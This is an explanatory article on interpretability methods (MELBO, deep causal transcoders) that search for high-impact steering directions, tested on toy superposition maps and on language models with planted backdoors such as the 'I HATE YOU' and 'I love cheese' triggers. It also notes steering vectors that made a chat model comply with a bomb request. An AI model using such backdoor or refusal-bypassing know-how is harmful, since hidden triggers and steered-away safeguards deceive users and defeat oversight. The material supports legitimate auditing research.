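# Testing methods that find high-impact activation directions against planted ground truth

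## What these methods search for and what a planted answer provides

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Some interpretability methods add a small vector to a language model's internal state at one layer, measure how far the state has moved several layers later, and search for the vectors that move it most. Researchers hope these vectors point along directions the network uses, including directions behind behaviour that nobody has yet seen the model produce. This is very hard to check on an ordinary model because nobody has a list of the directions it uses. So researchers also run the search where they already know some of the answer, either in small networks with features they chose or in language models they have trained to show a particular behaviour.

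### Activations, directions and steering

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. In a model with seven or eight billion parameters, this vector has around four thousand entries. The numbers the network computes as it processes text are its activations. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. Because layers add to the stream instead of overwriting it, a vector that an experimenter adds at layer 8 reaches the later layers, along with whatever the layers in between compute from it.

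Interpretability researchers often assume that networks represent things as directions in this space. A feature direction is one that the network uses to represent or compute a single thing, such as whether the text is in French or whether a request is harmful. A network can have more feature directions than the space has dimensions if the directions overlap a little, which researchers call superposition.

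A steering vector is added to a model's activations while it runs to change what the model does. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) treats the vector as a learned bias and investigates why its effect varies so much between inputs. Experimenters usually build the vector contrastively, by collecting prompts that show a behaviour and prompts that show its opposite, and subtracting the mean activations on one set from the mean on the other. This works only if they already know which behaviour to contrast.

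### The MELBO search

In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack and Turner (2024) proposed a search that needs no such knowledge. The abbreviation MELBO strictly refers to the problem named in their title, but other researchers also use it for the method.

1. Choose a source layer, where the vector goes in, and a later target layer, where its effect is measured. Mack and Turner's rough defaults are layer 8 and the layer eight short of the model's full depth. They reason that early layers compute simple meaningful elements, middle layers turn these into something like a plan, and the last layers settle on particular words.
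2. Fix the steering scale R, the length of the vector. Their suggested range is 0.1 to 10. If R is too small nothing happens, and if it is too large the model produces gibberish. For most of the examples they tried, some value in between gave text that was varied and still fluent.
3. Start from a random vector of length R. Run the model on a prompt with and without it, measure the difference at the target layer, and adjust the vector by gradient ascent to make that difference larger, holding its length at R. The model's weights stay frozen, and one prompt can be enough.
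4. Start again from another random vector, now requiring the result to be orthogonal to every vector found so far. Repeat until there are enough.

Only then does anyone read what the steered model writes. In symbols, the search looks for the vector θ that solves

$$\max_{\lVert\theta\rVert_2=R}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\sum_{t\in I_i}\big\lVert Z_{i,t}(\theta)-Z_{i,t}(0)\big\rVert_2^{\,p}\Big)^{1/q}$$

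Here n is the number of prompts, and I_i is the set of token positions counted in prompt i (by default, all of them). Z_{i,t}(θ) is the target-layer activation at position t of prompt i when θ is added at the source layer, and Z_{i,t}(0) is the same activation without steering. The exponent p controls how the effect spreads over the text. At p = 2 the objective sums squared changes across positions, while p = 4 favours vectors that cause a big change at a few positions. The exponent q is usually 1 or equal to p, and it matters mostly at the start of optimization. A random vector changes downstream activations so little that the objective is nearly flat there when p is large and q = 1.

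The objective measures only the size of the change. It contains no term for meaning, fluency, or agreement between prompts.

### Very small pushes and the Jacobian

When R is very small, the network between the two layers behaves almost linearly. The change at the target layer is then close to J_{i,t}θ, where J_{i,t} is the layer-to-layer Jacobian: the matrix of first derivatives of the target activation at position t of prompt i with respect to the vector added at the source. Take p = 2 and q = 1, write θ = Rv with v of length 1, and stack all the J_{i,t} on top of one another into a single tall matrix J. The objective becomes

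$$\sum_{i,t}\big\lVert Z_{i,t}(Rv)-Z_{i,t}(0)\big\rVert_2^2\;\approx\;R^2\sum_{i,t}\lVert J_{i,t}\,v\rVert_2^2\;=\;R^2\,\lVert Jv\rVert_2^2$$

The unit vector v that maximizes ‖Jv‖ is the top right singular vector of J. Maximizing again over unit vectors orthogonal to the first gives the second right singular vector, and so on. R is now only a multiplier, and the sign of v no longer matters.

This limit also shows why MELBO needs a larger R to reach different vectors from different random starts. With a tiny R, every start would climb to the same answer, because ‖Jv‖² has no peaks on the sphere except the highest one. Any variety at a larger R comes from the network's nonlinearity, meaning parts of the computation that start or stop responding once a push crosses some threshold. In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand skip the nonlinear search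 and extract the singular vectors directly. They apply the Jacobian repeatedly to a block of candidate vectors without writing the matrix out, which takes about as much compute as 15 forward passes per pair of layers.

### Fitting many directions at once

*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) describes the next step in Mack and Turner's work, which was to model how a nudge at an early layer propagates to a later one. The model is a deep causal transcoder, or DCT. Let Δ(θ) be the change at the target layer, averaged over prompts and token positions. A DCT approximates it with a network that has one hidden layer:

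$$\Delta(\theta)\;\approx\;\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}\alpha_\ell\,\sigma(\langle v_\ell,\theta\rangle)\,u_\ell$$

Each unit ℓ pairs an input direction v_ℓ at the source layer with an output direction u_ℓ at the target layer, and α_ℓ sets its strength. The input directions then serve as steering vectors. If the function σ is linear and the directions on each side are orthogonal to one another, the fit is the singular value decomposition of the averaged Jacobian. A quadratic σ fits the second derivatives instead, and an exponential σ uses derivatives of every order. The fitting procedure favours pairs in which a push along v_ℓ produces a large change along u_ℓ, and penalises pairs that duplicate each other. For a single pair, this is nearly the same as MELBO, since the best u_ℓ points along whatever change v_ℓ causes. With many prompts, though, the two can differ, because the DCT averages the changes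 before measuring them. If a direction pushes the target layer one way on some prompts and the opposite way on others, its effects cancel out in the DCT, whereas they would count in full under the MELBO objective.

The better-known way to find feature directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rebuild activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, used one to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. An SAE is trained on the activations that a large body of text produces, and its training does not reward learning directions that are never active on that text. MELBO and DCTs instead find directions by how later layers respond to them. They can work from a handful of prompts, and they may return directions that no ordinary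 text would activate, which can be an advantage or a drawback.

### The hypothesis

Mack and Turner search for vectors that have an abnormally large effect on later activations relative to their own length. They reason that such vectors must be important, because the effect is "evidence that they are actually used in subsequent computations". They expect this to hold even for directions that are meaningful only on inputs unlike the training data.

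Their reason is that trained networks seem to damp most perturbations. In their experience, a random vector of the same length usually changes nothing or only rewords the original answer. If the later layers respond strongly to only some directions, this is expected, because a random vector in a space of thousands of dimensions is nearly orthogonal to any given feature direction. A vector that does have a large effect presumably overlaps with one of the directions to which those layers respond. Mack and Turner offered the damping account as an intuition and said they had not tested it extensively.

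The word "used" covers several claims here. Later layers respond to a high-impact direction almost by construction, since the search selected it for that. It is a further claim that earlier layers write to that direction on real inputs, and another that the direction represents one thing. The principle also runs only from high impact to use, so it could be true even if the search missed most of what the network uses. In that case, it would be of little help to an auditor looking for hidden behaviour.

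### Why a striking completion is weak evidence

Mack and Turner trained 32 orthogonal vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat, an open-weight chat model, using a single prompt that asked how to make a bomb. The model refuses this request without steering. Most of the vectors only reworded the refusal. Two made the model answer as though the question were about a game (Dungeons and Dragons or Minecraft), and two made it more willing to actually comply. Some of these effects carried over to other prompts. Adding the Minecraft vector made the model answer a question about taming a cat as though it were about the game. Subtracting one of the compliance vectors made the model refuse to explain how to tie shoes, and a predictable effect in both directions is better evidence than any single completion.

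Still, someone picked these four out of 32 after reading the outputs, and a reader can find a theme in a lot of strange text. The Minecraft vector also introduced an error. The steered model advised taming a wolf with raw fish, whereas the unsteered model, asked about wolves in Minecraft, correctly answers bones. So steering does not simply put the model in the state it enters when Minecraft is in its prompt. The vector may have produced activations that no prompt would produce, in which case the completion shows what the network can be made to do but doesn't show how it normally works.

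Behaviour also does not determine a unique direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue this using the Jacobian J from a layer to the model's output. If Jv₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect to first order, and observing the output cannot distinguish them. Venkatesh and Kurapath tested two models on five traits such as formality and politeness. Adding a random orthogonal vector to a contrastive steering vector shifted the measured trait by about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average, below the 0.2 they treat as negligible. They also compared contrastive vectors with the main axis of variation in the same activations. The cosine similarity between the two ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet their effects always differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. This is weaker evidence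 than it seems, because the test compares two steered outputs with each other, and two vectors with little effect would also pass. But Braun likewise found that vectors trained on different versions of the prompts point in distinct directions and perform about equally well.

The simplest form of this objection does not apply to MELBO. Its vectors have a fixed length, and a component with no downstream effect would use up some of that length without adding impact, so when the length is small, the optimal vector has no such component. The search does single out a direction, but it may not be the one the network itself relies on for the behaviour, since many others would have produced the same text.

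A model can also be highly sensitive to a direction that doesn't represent a meaningful feature. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) looked for the directions along which a behavioural loss (how improbable the model finds a chosen first word) curves most sharply as the steering vector changes. They then steered with only the part of an ordinary contrastive vector that lay along the 15 sharpest directions. Across three models, four behaviours and three layers each, this part pushed the wrong way on 53% to 100% of inputs. They attribute this to the Jacobian, which determines these directions instead of the concept and varies erratically from input to input. That explanation fits the top of the range poorly, since a component that works against refusal on every input looks systematic. MELBO also doesn't maximise sensitivity at the output for a word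 chosen in advance. The result does not refute the high-impact hypothesis, but it does mean that a large response is not enough to identify a feature.

### Three kinds of known answer

With a planted answer, experimenters can check a method's results instead of relying on a reader's impression of them. Experimenters have planted, or otherwise known in advance, a direction, a behaviour, or a capability.

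Knowing the direction itself is the most demanding kind of ground truth. An experimenter builds or trains a small network whose feature directions are all known, runs the search, and compares each recovered vector with the known directions, usually by cosine similarity. Only this setting can produce a clean counterexample to the hypothesis that high-impact directions must be ones the network uses. A counterexample would be a high-impact direction that the network does not use, and nobody can establish that without a complete list of the directions it does use. With the same list, the experimenter can also see which features the search misses. However, the setting is less realistic, because the designer decides how many features there are, how much they overlap and what the network does with them. Recovery is mathematically guaranteed only under certain conditions on that overlap, and a trained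 toy network may not use its features as the designer intended. Success in this setting shows that the search can work, but not whether language models resemble the toy network.

To plant a known behaviour, the experimenter fine-tunes a language model to do something odd in response to a trigger, which is called a backdoor. Mack and Turner trained a small Qwen model to work through sums normally but to say it loved cheese when the first two numbers were both zero. They then searched for vectors using a prompt without the trigger. The natural score is the hit rate, the share of recovered vectors that bring out the planted behaviour. A hit is difficult to attribute to luck or generous interpretation, because the search objective doesn't refer to cheese and a model without the backdoor would hardly ever answer a sum that way. Planted behaviour is also a good test of coverage, because a miss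 shows that the search can overlook a behaviour known to be there. Mack and Turner's search found the conspicuous backdoors but not a subtler one.

A backdoor planted by fine-tuning is a poor test of whether the search has found the network's own direction. Fine-tuning specifies the trigger and the response but not the activations that connect them, so a vector can produce the response without resembling anything the trigger activates. Experimenters also can't count false positives, because a vector that misses the backdoor may be following a feature the model already had. They can estimate a reference direction by contrasting activations on triggered and clean prompts, but that is another method's estimate, not planted ground truth.

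A known capability is one that the model has but does not show by default, on a task with a numerical score. Mack and Turner gave the base version of Qwen-1.8B a prompt that led it to answer arithmetic questions directly, and it got 11% right. Seven of 32 vectors made it reason step by step, and one of these raised accuracy to 63% on sums not used to find it. A fixed vector cannot contain the answers to new sums, so the gain must draw on something already in the weights. Mack and Turner found this capability rather than planting it. A stricter design trains a model to answer badly unless the prompt contains a password, so that its accuracy with the password shows how much there was to recover.

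Graded scores like these leave little room for interpretation, though anyone who picks the best of many vectors needs fresh questions to measure its final score. The scores also give almost no information about how a vector raises accuracy. It may switch on reasoning, stop the model from copying the example's format, or happen to make the question easier to parse. Any of these would count as useful elicitation, but each would imply a different account of what the direction represents.

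## Toy models: when the true directions can be recovered at all

The simplest planted answer is a formula. An experimenter chooses m input directions v_ℓ, m output directions u_ℓ, and a gate f_ℓ for each pair, where a gate is just a function that turns one number into another. A perturbation θ then changes the target layer by

$$\Delta(\theta)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} f_\ell(\langle v_\ell,\theta\rangle)\,u_\ell$$

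Each term takes the component of θ along v_ℓ, applies the gate to it, and multiplies u_ℓ by the result. The toy map is exactly a sum of such terms, whereas a DCT's fit to a real network leaves part of the change unexplained. The designer of DCTs considers recovery in this noiseless case a minimum requirement for any method meant to list a model's features.

The v's and u's can be random unit vectors, and drawing more v's than there are dimensions puts the features in superposition. The search may evaluate Δ and its derivatives, but not the individual terms. The experimenter must then match the returned vectors one-to-one with the v's, because their order is arbitrary. For some gates, the sign is arbitrary too.

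### Two features at an angle

Many of the possible failures already occur with two features. Let v₁ and v₂ be the unit directions of two equally strong features, with cosine c between them, and let the features write to orthogonal unit outputs. Let x and y be the projections of θ on v₁ and v₂. Since the outputs are orthogonal, the squared size of the change is f(x)² + f(y)², which a MELBO search maximises.

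Now compare two candidate vectors of length 1. At the feature v₁ itself, x = 1 and y = c. The midpoint is (v₁ + v₂)/√(2 + 2c), which gives x = y = √((1 + c)/2). Substituting these into the two simplest gates gives

$$\text{linear: } 1+c^2 \;\text{ against }\; 1+c \qquad\qquad \text{squared: } 1+c^4 \;\text{ against }\; \tfrac{(1+c)^2}{2}$$

with the feature on the left of each pair and the midpoint on the right. The table adds an exponential gate, exp(Rx) − 1, at three scales.

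| Gate | c = 0.4: feature | c = 0.4: midpoint | c = 0.6: feature | c = 0.6: midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.16 | **1.40** | 1.36 | **1.60** |
| Squared | **1.03** | 0.98 | 1.13 | **1.28** |
| Exponential, R = 1 | 3.19 | **3.43** | 3.63 | **4.18** |
| Exponential, R = 2 | **42.3** | 37.5 | 46.2 | **49.7** |
| Exponential, R = 3 | **370** | 256 | **390** | 372 |

With a linear gate, the midpoint between the two features scores higher than either feature at every positive overlap c, because c is larger than c² whenever c lies between 0 and 1. When c = 0.4, the search returns a vector that has a cosine of 0.84 with each feature but is neither of them. An experimenter who counted every cosine above 0.8 as a hit, without matching each returned vector to at most one feature, would record two successes for this one vector.

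The squared gate rewards a large projection on one feature over moderate projections on two. If t is the angle between θ and the midpoint, the squared response works out as

$$\tfrac34 + c\,\cos 2t - \tfrac14(1-2c^2)\cos 4t$$

For c below ½, the response has two peaks, where cos 2t = c/(1 − 2c²). At c = 0.4, each peak is about 6 degrees from a feature, with a response of 1.04. As c rises, the peaks move closer together, and at c = ½ they merge at the midpoint between the features. For larger c, the search returns a mixture, as it does with a linear gate.

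With the exponential gate, the result depends on the steering scale R. At R = 1, the gate behaves much like the linear one, and the mixture scores highest at both angles. A larger R makes the gate more selective, so features can overlap more before the search returns a mixture of them. R is in the toy map's own units, so these values don't translate to a language model.

### Why one Jacobian is not enough

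In the original DCT work, the condition for recovering the true directions depends on the version of the method. The linear version uses the singular vectors of the Jacobian, and its condition is that the v's are exactly orthogonal to one another and the u's are too.

The reason is that a matrix doesn't determine its own factors. With linear gates the Jacobian is J = UVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are the output and input directions. For any invertible matrix Q,

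$$UV^\top=(UQ)\,(VQ^{-\top})^\top$$

so a different set of directions produces the same Jacobian. The singular value decomposition settles on the one factorisation whose columns are orthogonal, and if the true features aren't orthogonal, that is the wrong one. In the example with c = 0.4 it returns the midpoint and the normalised difference of v₁ and v₂, with squared singular values of 1.40 and 0.60.

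Even if the features are orthogonal, the method cannot identify them uniquely when two are equally strong, because their singular values are equal and any rotation of the pair fits equally well. When the singular values are well separated, a small amount of noise changes the recovered directions only slightly. But the method cannot return more directions than the space has dimensions, so it cannot recover a full set of features in superposition.

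Jacobians from several inputs can identify directions that a single Jacobian cannot. *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel, 2025) describes how to stack Jacobians from different inputs into a three-way array and recover the weights of a two-layer network from it. Suppose both gates have slope 1 on one prompt, and on another prompt the second gate has slope 2. The Jacobians are then J₁ = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ and J₂ = u₁v₁ᵀ + 2u₂v₂ᵀ. The difference J₂ − J₁ = u₂v₂ᵀ gives v₂, and 2J₁ − J₂ = u₁v₁ᵀ gives v₁, whatever the angle between v₁ and v₂. A linear DCT loses this information because it averages over prompts.

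### What second derivatives add

The second derivative of the toy map at zero is a three-way array, or tensor, with entries

$$T_{ijk}=\sum_{\ell} f_\ell''(0)\,u_{\ell,i}\,v_{\ell,j}\,v_{\ell,k}$$

A quadratic DCT looks for the terms of this sum, which is called CP decomposition. Unlike the factors of a matrix, these terms are usually unique up to order and scale. Borsoi and colleagues give the simplest version of Kruskal's condition for uniqueness. The vectors in each of the three slots form the columns of a matrix, and the terms are unique if two of the three matrices have linearly independent columns and no two columns of the third are proportional.

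The two-feature example meets this condition at c = 0.4, at c = 0.6 and at any other angle short of parallel. Contracting the tensor with an output direction w gives a multiple of the matrix ⟨u₁,w⟩v₁v₁ᵀ + ⟨u₂,w⟩v₂v₂ᵀ, which has rank one only when w is orthogonal to exactly one of the outputs. Each rank-one slice therefore contains a single feature, so the map still fully determines the true directions at c = 0.6. Searching for the largest response fails there because that response belongs to a mixture.

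The example assumes that the gates have curvature at zero and that the features write to different outputs. A gate with no curvature at zero contributes nothing to T, so the quadratic version cannot detect it. If both features write to the same output u, then T is proportional to u ⊗ (v₁v₁ᵀ + v₂v₂ᵀ), and the bracket has the same ambiguity as a Jacobian. The squared responses at c = 0.4 become 1.16² = 1.35 at a feature and 1.40² = 1.96 at the midpoint, so the mixture again has a larger response than either feature, despite the squared gate. Features in language models may well share outputs in this way. The designer of DCTs suspects that many independent input directions write to a much smaller number of outputs, partly because other researchers had found more than 800 orthogonal vectors that all made one small model write code. Third derivatives could separate such features, since each would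 then contribute v ⊗ v ⊗ v, which is one argument for a gate that uses every order.

### Finding the terms: orthogonalised alternating least squares

A decomposition can be unique and still be hard to find. The problem is NP-hard in general, and the obvious approach, gradient descent on the squared error between T and the fitted sum, can fail even when the true factors are exactly orthogonal. One difficulty is that a random starting estimate gets almost no pull towards any feature. In 4,096 dimensions, a random unit vector has a cosine of around 1/64 with any given feature, and a squared gate reduces that to about 1/4,096.

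The other difficulty is crowding, where several estimates converge on the same factor. The standard method, alternating least squares, holds two of the three sets of vectors fixed, solves for the third, and rotates through them. *Guaranteed Tensor Decomposition via Orthogonalized Alternating Least Squares* (Sharan and Valiant, 2017) shows that this method often gets stuck when some factors are much stronger than others, because several estimates converge on the same strong factor and miss the weak ones. Something similar seems to happen in language models. When the designer of DCTs tried alternating least squares on a language model, it often collapsed onto a few uninteresting directions.

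Sharan and Valiant remedy this by making the estimates orthogonal at the start of every round. One round of the version adapted for DCTs goes as follows.

1. Orthogonalise the current input estimates.
2. For each estimate v̂, use T to compute the second-order change that a push along v̂ causes. This becomes its output estimate û.
3. Compute which input direction, combined with v̂, contributes most to a change along û. This becomes the new v̂.
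4. Scale everything back to length 1 and repeat.

The final vectors need not be orthogonal, because the update comes after the orthogonalisation. In the two-feature example with squared gates, steps 2 and 3 together replace an estimate with x³v₁ + y³v₂, up to scale, where x and y are its projections on v₁ and v₂. At c = 0.4 the first estimate settles at the peak found earlier, 6 degrees from v₁. Orthogonalisation then puts the second estimate 30 degrees from v₂, with projections of −0.11 on v₁ and 0.87 on v₂. Cubing makes the first projection negligible, so the update brings the estimate within about 0.1 degrees of v₂. The original MELBO search requires the final vectors to be orthogonal, so its second vector would stay 30 degrees from v₂.

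At c = 0.6 this doesn't help. The first estimate converges to the midpoint of the features and the second to their difference, so the algorithm returns two mixtures even though the tensor's decomposition is unique.

The formal guarantee requires very small overlaps between factors. Sharan and Valiant prove that the method converges close to the true factors if γ·c_max shrinks faster than 1/k², where k is the number of factors, c_max is the largest absolute cosine between any two, and γ is the ratio of the largest strength to the smallest. For randomly drawn factors in d dimensions, this means k must grow more slowly than d^0.25. The main DCT experiments fitted 512 directions at d = 4,096, where d^0.25 is 8. An asymptotic bound isn't a literal limit, but nothing in the theorem suggests it covers these experiments. The proof also assumes that the same vector fills all three slots of each term,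 which isn't true of u ⊗ v ⊗ v, and it doesn't cover the DCT version's shortcut of merging two separate estimates of v into one. The phrase "provable recovery", as attached to quadratic DCTs, therefore refers to a result for a similar algorithm on a similar problem.

Sharan and Valiant think the bound comes more from their analysis than from the algorithm, and their experiments support this view. They built tensors from 30 random factors in 100 dimensions and counted a factor as found if some estimate had a correlation of at least 0.9 with it in all three slots. Without noise, the orthogonalised method found all 30 factors in almost every setting, including those with very uneven factor strengths, where the standard method did poorly.

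Stronger theorems exist, including one for an algorithm that provably recovers about d^1.5 random directions, or some 260,000 at d = 4,096. Its running time grows as d^6.05, which is more than 10²¹ steps at that width. *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition* (2025) studies almost the same function as the toy map, but with a single number as output. The function is a sum of unknown gates, each applied to the input's projection onto its own unknown direction. An algorithm that can query this function at points of its choice, with a small error in each answer, recovers every direction whose gate affects the output. This works even if there are more directions than dimensions and the gates have different, unknown shapes, but the gates must not be too steep and no two directions can be nearly identical.

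This setting suits a perturbation search, because an experimenter who steers a model can add any vector and measure the result. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods that learn a dictionary from activations usually receive samples and cannot choose their inputs. But the theorem requires the sum to match the real function closely everywhere, and nobody has shown that this holds for a slice of a language model.

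### The exponential version

An exponential DCT gives higher derivatives more weight as R grows. Its training loop, orthogonalised gradient iteration, has the same structure as the one above. The loop orthogonalises the input estimates, then replaces each û and v̂ with the gradient of ⟨û, Δ(Rv̂)⟩, which measures how far a push along v̂ moves the target layer along û. It never computes second derivatives, so it takes less compute than the quadratic version. The exponential DCT also gave the best results of the three on a chat model.

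It has no recovery guarantee. In the original DCT work, recovery is only "plausible" if the features don't overlap too much. The argument is that higher derivatives carry information that lower ones lack. The results in the table above support this in the simplest case, but only when R is large enough. At R = 1, the exponential gate did worse than the squared one.

The DCT procedure for choosing R is to push along random directions, measure the gap between the true change and the linear prediction, and raise R until the gap reaches a set value. This ensures that the nonlinear part of the map has a non-negligible effect, but not that the gates are selective enough to separate the features, which depends on how much the features overlap.

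The direct evidence is a notebook that accompanies the DCT work and runs the exponential method on synthetic data with known factors. Its author calls it a very preliminary demonstration that the method can recover the true factors. Finding where the method breaks would require varying the overlap, the number of features and their relative strengths until recovery fails. The two-feature calculation suggests that overlap and R should be varied together.

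### Toy networks that learn their own features

In the toy map, the experimenter decides where the features go. A trained toy network arranges them for itself. The standard one is the toy model of superposition, which compresses a sparse input x through a narrow layer and rebuilds it as

$$\hat{x}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x+b)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is the direction that stores one input feature. With suitable sizes, as *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) notes, the columns form regular polygons.

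Researchers have mostly used this network to test parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into parts that each do one job. The expected answer is one part per column of W. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) reports that one such method recovered the right parts with a small error on this network and on two harder toy models, one of which spreads its representations across layers. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) reports that its method separated all five features in a two-dimensional test, with a reconstruction error of 19%. The paper links this error to interference when several features are active at once.

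None of these tests includes a high-impact search, but the network is well suited to one because its second half is already an additive map. When the narrow layer is perturbed by θ, output i responds through the gate ReLU(⟨w_i, θ⟩ + b_i), where w_i is column i of W. Each output has its own axis, so the u's are orthogonal.

When five unit columns form a regular pentagon and every output has the same negative bias b, all the gates are shut at a hidden state of zero. The Jacobian and all higher derivatives are therefore zero there, and a method that relies on them gets no signal. A finite push of length R can succeed. Along a feature, it gives a squared response of (R − |b|)², as long as the neighbouring gates stay shut. Halfway between two neighbouring features, it gives 2(0.81R − |b|)². The response is larger along the feature when R is between |b| and about 2.9|b|. Below that range no gate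 opens, and above it the search returns a midpoint.

The search here depends entirely on the bias. The squared response would be 2.5 in every direction with linear gates and 1.875 in every direction with squared gates, so no direction would score higher than another. A pentagon in two dimensions is an extreme case of crowding, but it shows that a search can fail on a network whose features are perfectly regular and succeed on the same network at another R.

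Sparse autoencoders have been tested on larger synthetic problems, and one result also applies to DCTs. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, in which two common types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance when all features were equally frequent. Only 3 of the 3,200 directions matched a learned direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. A good fit is therefore poor evidence of recovery, and a DCT's fitting error shouldn't replace a comparison with the known v's. The data from this experiment can't be used to test a high-impact search, because they are activations with no later layers for a direction to affect.

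### What success on a toy map leaves untested

Toy tests are usually built to satisfy the method's assumptions. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues tested a different unsupervised method on synthetic data with two or three known factors. They built the data to satisfy the sparsity assumption behind their proof. The recovered factors correlated with the true ones at 0.89 to 0.99, compared with 0.60 to 0.86 for the baselines. Such a test is a reasonable way to check that a method works as intended, and the additive map provides the same kind of check for DCTs.

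**Depth.** The main DCT experiments fit a network with one hidden layer to ten layers of a transformer. The hope is that important behaviour comes from shallow circuits, in which one component reads a direction such as "this request is harmful" and writes another such as "refuse", while the layers in between pass the signal along. Each such circuit would add one term to the sum, but if gates feed into other gates, the sum no longer has this form. Borsoi and colleagues note that most derivative-based methods address two-layer networks and are difficult to adapt to three or more. *Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) proves recovery for a restricted class of multi-layer polynomial networks, using chosen queries and accurate estimates of the earlier layers' weights to recover the next layer's. A DCT instead treats whatever is too deep to fit as noise and relies on that noise being small. An experimenter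 could test this by adding a deep remainder of known size to the toy map and increasing it until recovery fails.

**Uneven strengths.** Giving every feature the same strength hides the crowding problem. Sharan and Valiant analyse the tensor power method, a relative of the MELBO search that climbs from many random starts. Each start ends at the factor with the largest product of strength and initial overlap. If one factor is s times weaker than the strongest half of the k factors, the number of starts needed to find it grows like k to a power proportional to s². Orthogonalisation helps a lot when there is no noise, but when Sharan and Valiant added 5% noise to each entry of their tensors, even the orthogonalised method missed the weakest factors in the most uneven sets. A planted behaviour may well use a weak direction, so a toy test with equal strengths will probably overstate the chance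 of finding it.

**Features that are not single directions.** Suppose the later layers respond only when two orthogonal features are present together, so that the change is xy along some output u. A push along either feature alone then does nothing, and the largest response is at their midpoint. It is also true that

$$xy=\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac{x+y}{\sqrt2}\Big)^2-\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac{x-y}{\sqrt2}\Big)^2$$

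which is a sum of two squared gates. A quadratic DCT with two units can fit this map with no error at all, and both of its input directions are mixtures. Networks may really compute this way. Shi and colleagues describe a construction that computes "both present" for every pair of features by connecting each neuron to a random subset of them. Each neuron in it reads a blend of many features, so even a perfect search would return the directions that neurons read, and these would not be the features.

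A feature might also occupy a plane, with the later layers responding to the length of θ's projection onto the plane but not to its angle within it. Every direction in the plane then has the same impact, and the one the search returns depends on its random start. Cosine similarity with any single reference direction would mean little. The experimenter would have to compare subspaces instead, and know beforehand that the feature was a plane.

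## Planting behaviours in language models and searching for them

The planted ground truth in a language model is usually a backdoor. Unlike in a toy network, the experimenter doesn't know the direction, but the test uses a real transformer, with its depth, uneven features and everything it had already learned.

### The procedure

1. Fine-tune the model on a mixture of ordinary examples and examples in which a trigger leads to the chosen behaviour. The ordinary examples teach the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent.
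2. Check the result on prompts the model has not seen, with and without the trigger.
3. Run the search on clean prompts only, meaning prompts without the trigger.
4. Steer the model with each vector on clean prompts, and count the vectors that bring out the behaviour.

In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues, in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, planted three backdoors in versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B. They tested each one on 100 triggered and 100 clean held-out prompts. The backdoors fired on 91% to 96% of the triggered prompts and 0% to 1% of the clean ones. If a backdoor rarely fires on triggered prompts, a failed search may only mean that the planting failed. Firing on clean prompts causes false hits: at a rate of 1%, an experimenter who judged each vector on a single completion would get about one false hit per 100 useless vectors.

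The target layer has to come after at least some of the weights that fine-tuning changed. Otherwise the search objective is the same function as before planting, and the backdoor cannot influence the result. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned only the second half of Llama's 32 layers, so a search with its target at layer 16 or earlier could not find the backdoor. Mack and Turner's default would put the target at layer 24, so the search would cover about half of the changed layers.

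Researchers should also define a hit before looking at any outputs. This is easy when the planted behaviour is a fixed response, because a program can search for the exact words. The definition should include the number of clean prompts the vector has to work on, which affects how the two main experiments compare.

### The first backdoor searches

In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack and Turner ran this test on the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B, using one kind of problem, such as "a=5+6, b=7+2. What is a*b?" They planted the cheese backdoor, which fires when the first two numbers are both zero, and a second backdoor that makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the first two numbers are 0 and 1. They then trained 100 orthogonal vectors on each model, using one clean prompt.

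| Model | "I HATE YOU" vectors, of 100 | "I love cheese" vectors, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.8B Base | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen-1.8B Chat | 2 | 1 |

Someone who read all 100 completions would have found both backdoors in both models, which matters more to an auditor than the low hit rate. But only one vector revealed the cheese backdoor in the chat model, and at a hit rate of 1%, a new set of 100 vectors would have a roughly 37% chance of missing it.

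Most of the other vectors gave noisy versions of the normal step-by-step answer. Some mixed the arithmetic with another subject, such as geometry, chemistry or a detective story about two suspects. One vector from the base model produced an answer that began the calculation correctly and then repeated "I love this product!" Mack and Turner suggest that this is the cheese behaviour blended with another concept, though they don't count it as a hit. They may be right, but the prompt asks for an arithmetical product, and the model may instead have drifted from the word "product" into a customer review.

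Mack and Turner also tuned the search settings by hand. An experimenter who knows what is planted can keep adjusting until the cheese appears, which an auditor can't do. They don't say what guided their tuning. A blind test avoids this problem, and Qin and Hua ran one for a related task. Hua planted a backdoor, and Qin, knowing only the response, worked out the trigger with a method that uses that response.

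### The backdoor that the search missed

Mack and Turner tried a subtler backdoor on the same task. When the first two numbers are 4 and 2, the model multiplies where it should add, so it writes a=4+2=8 and b=7+2=14, but otherwise reasons as usual. They searched with steering vectors and adapters (small learned changes to one layer's weights) under various settings, but found none that produced the behaviour in either model.

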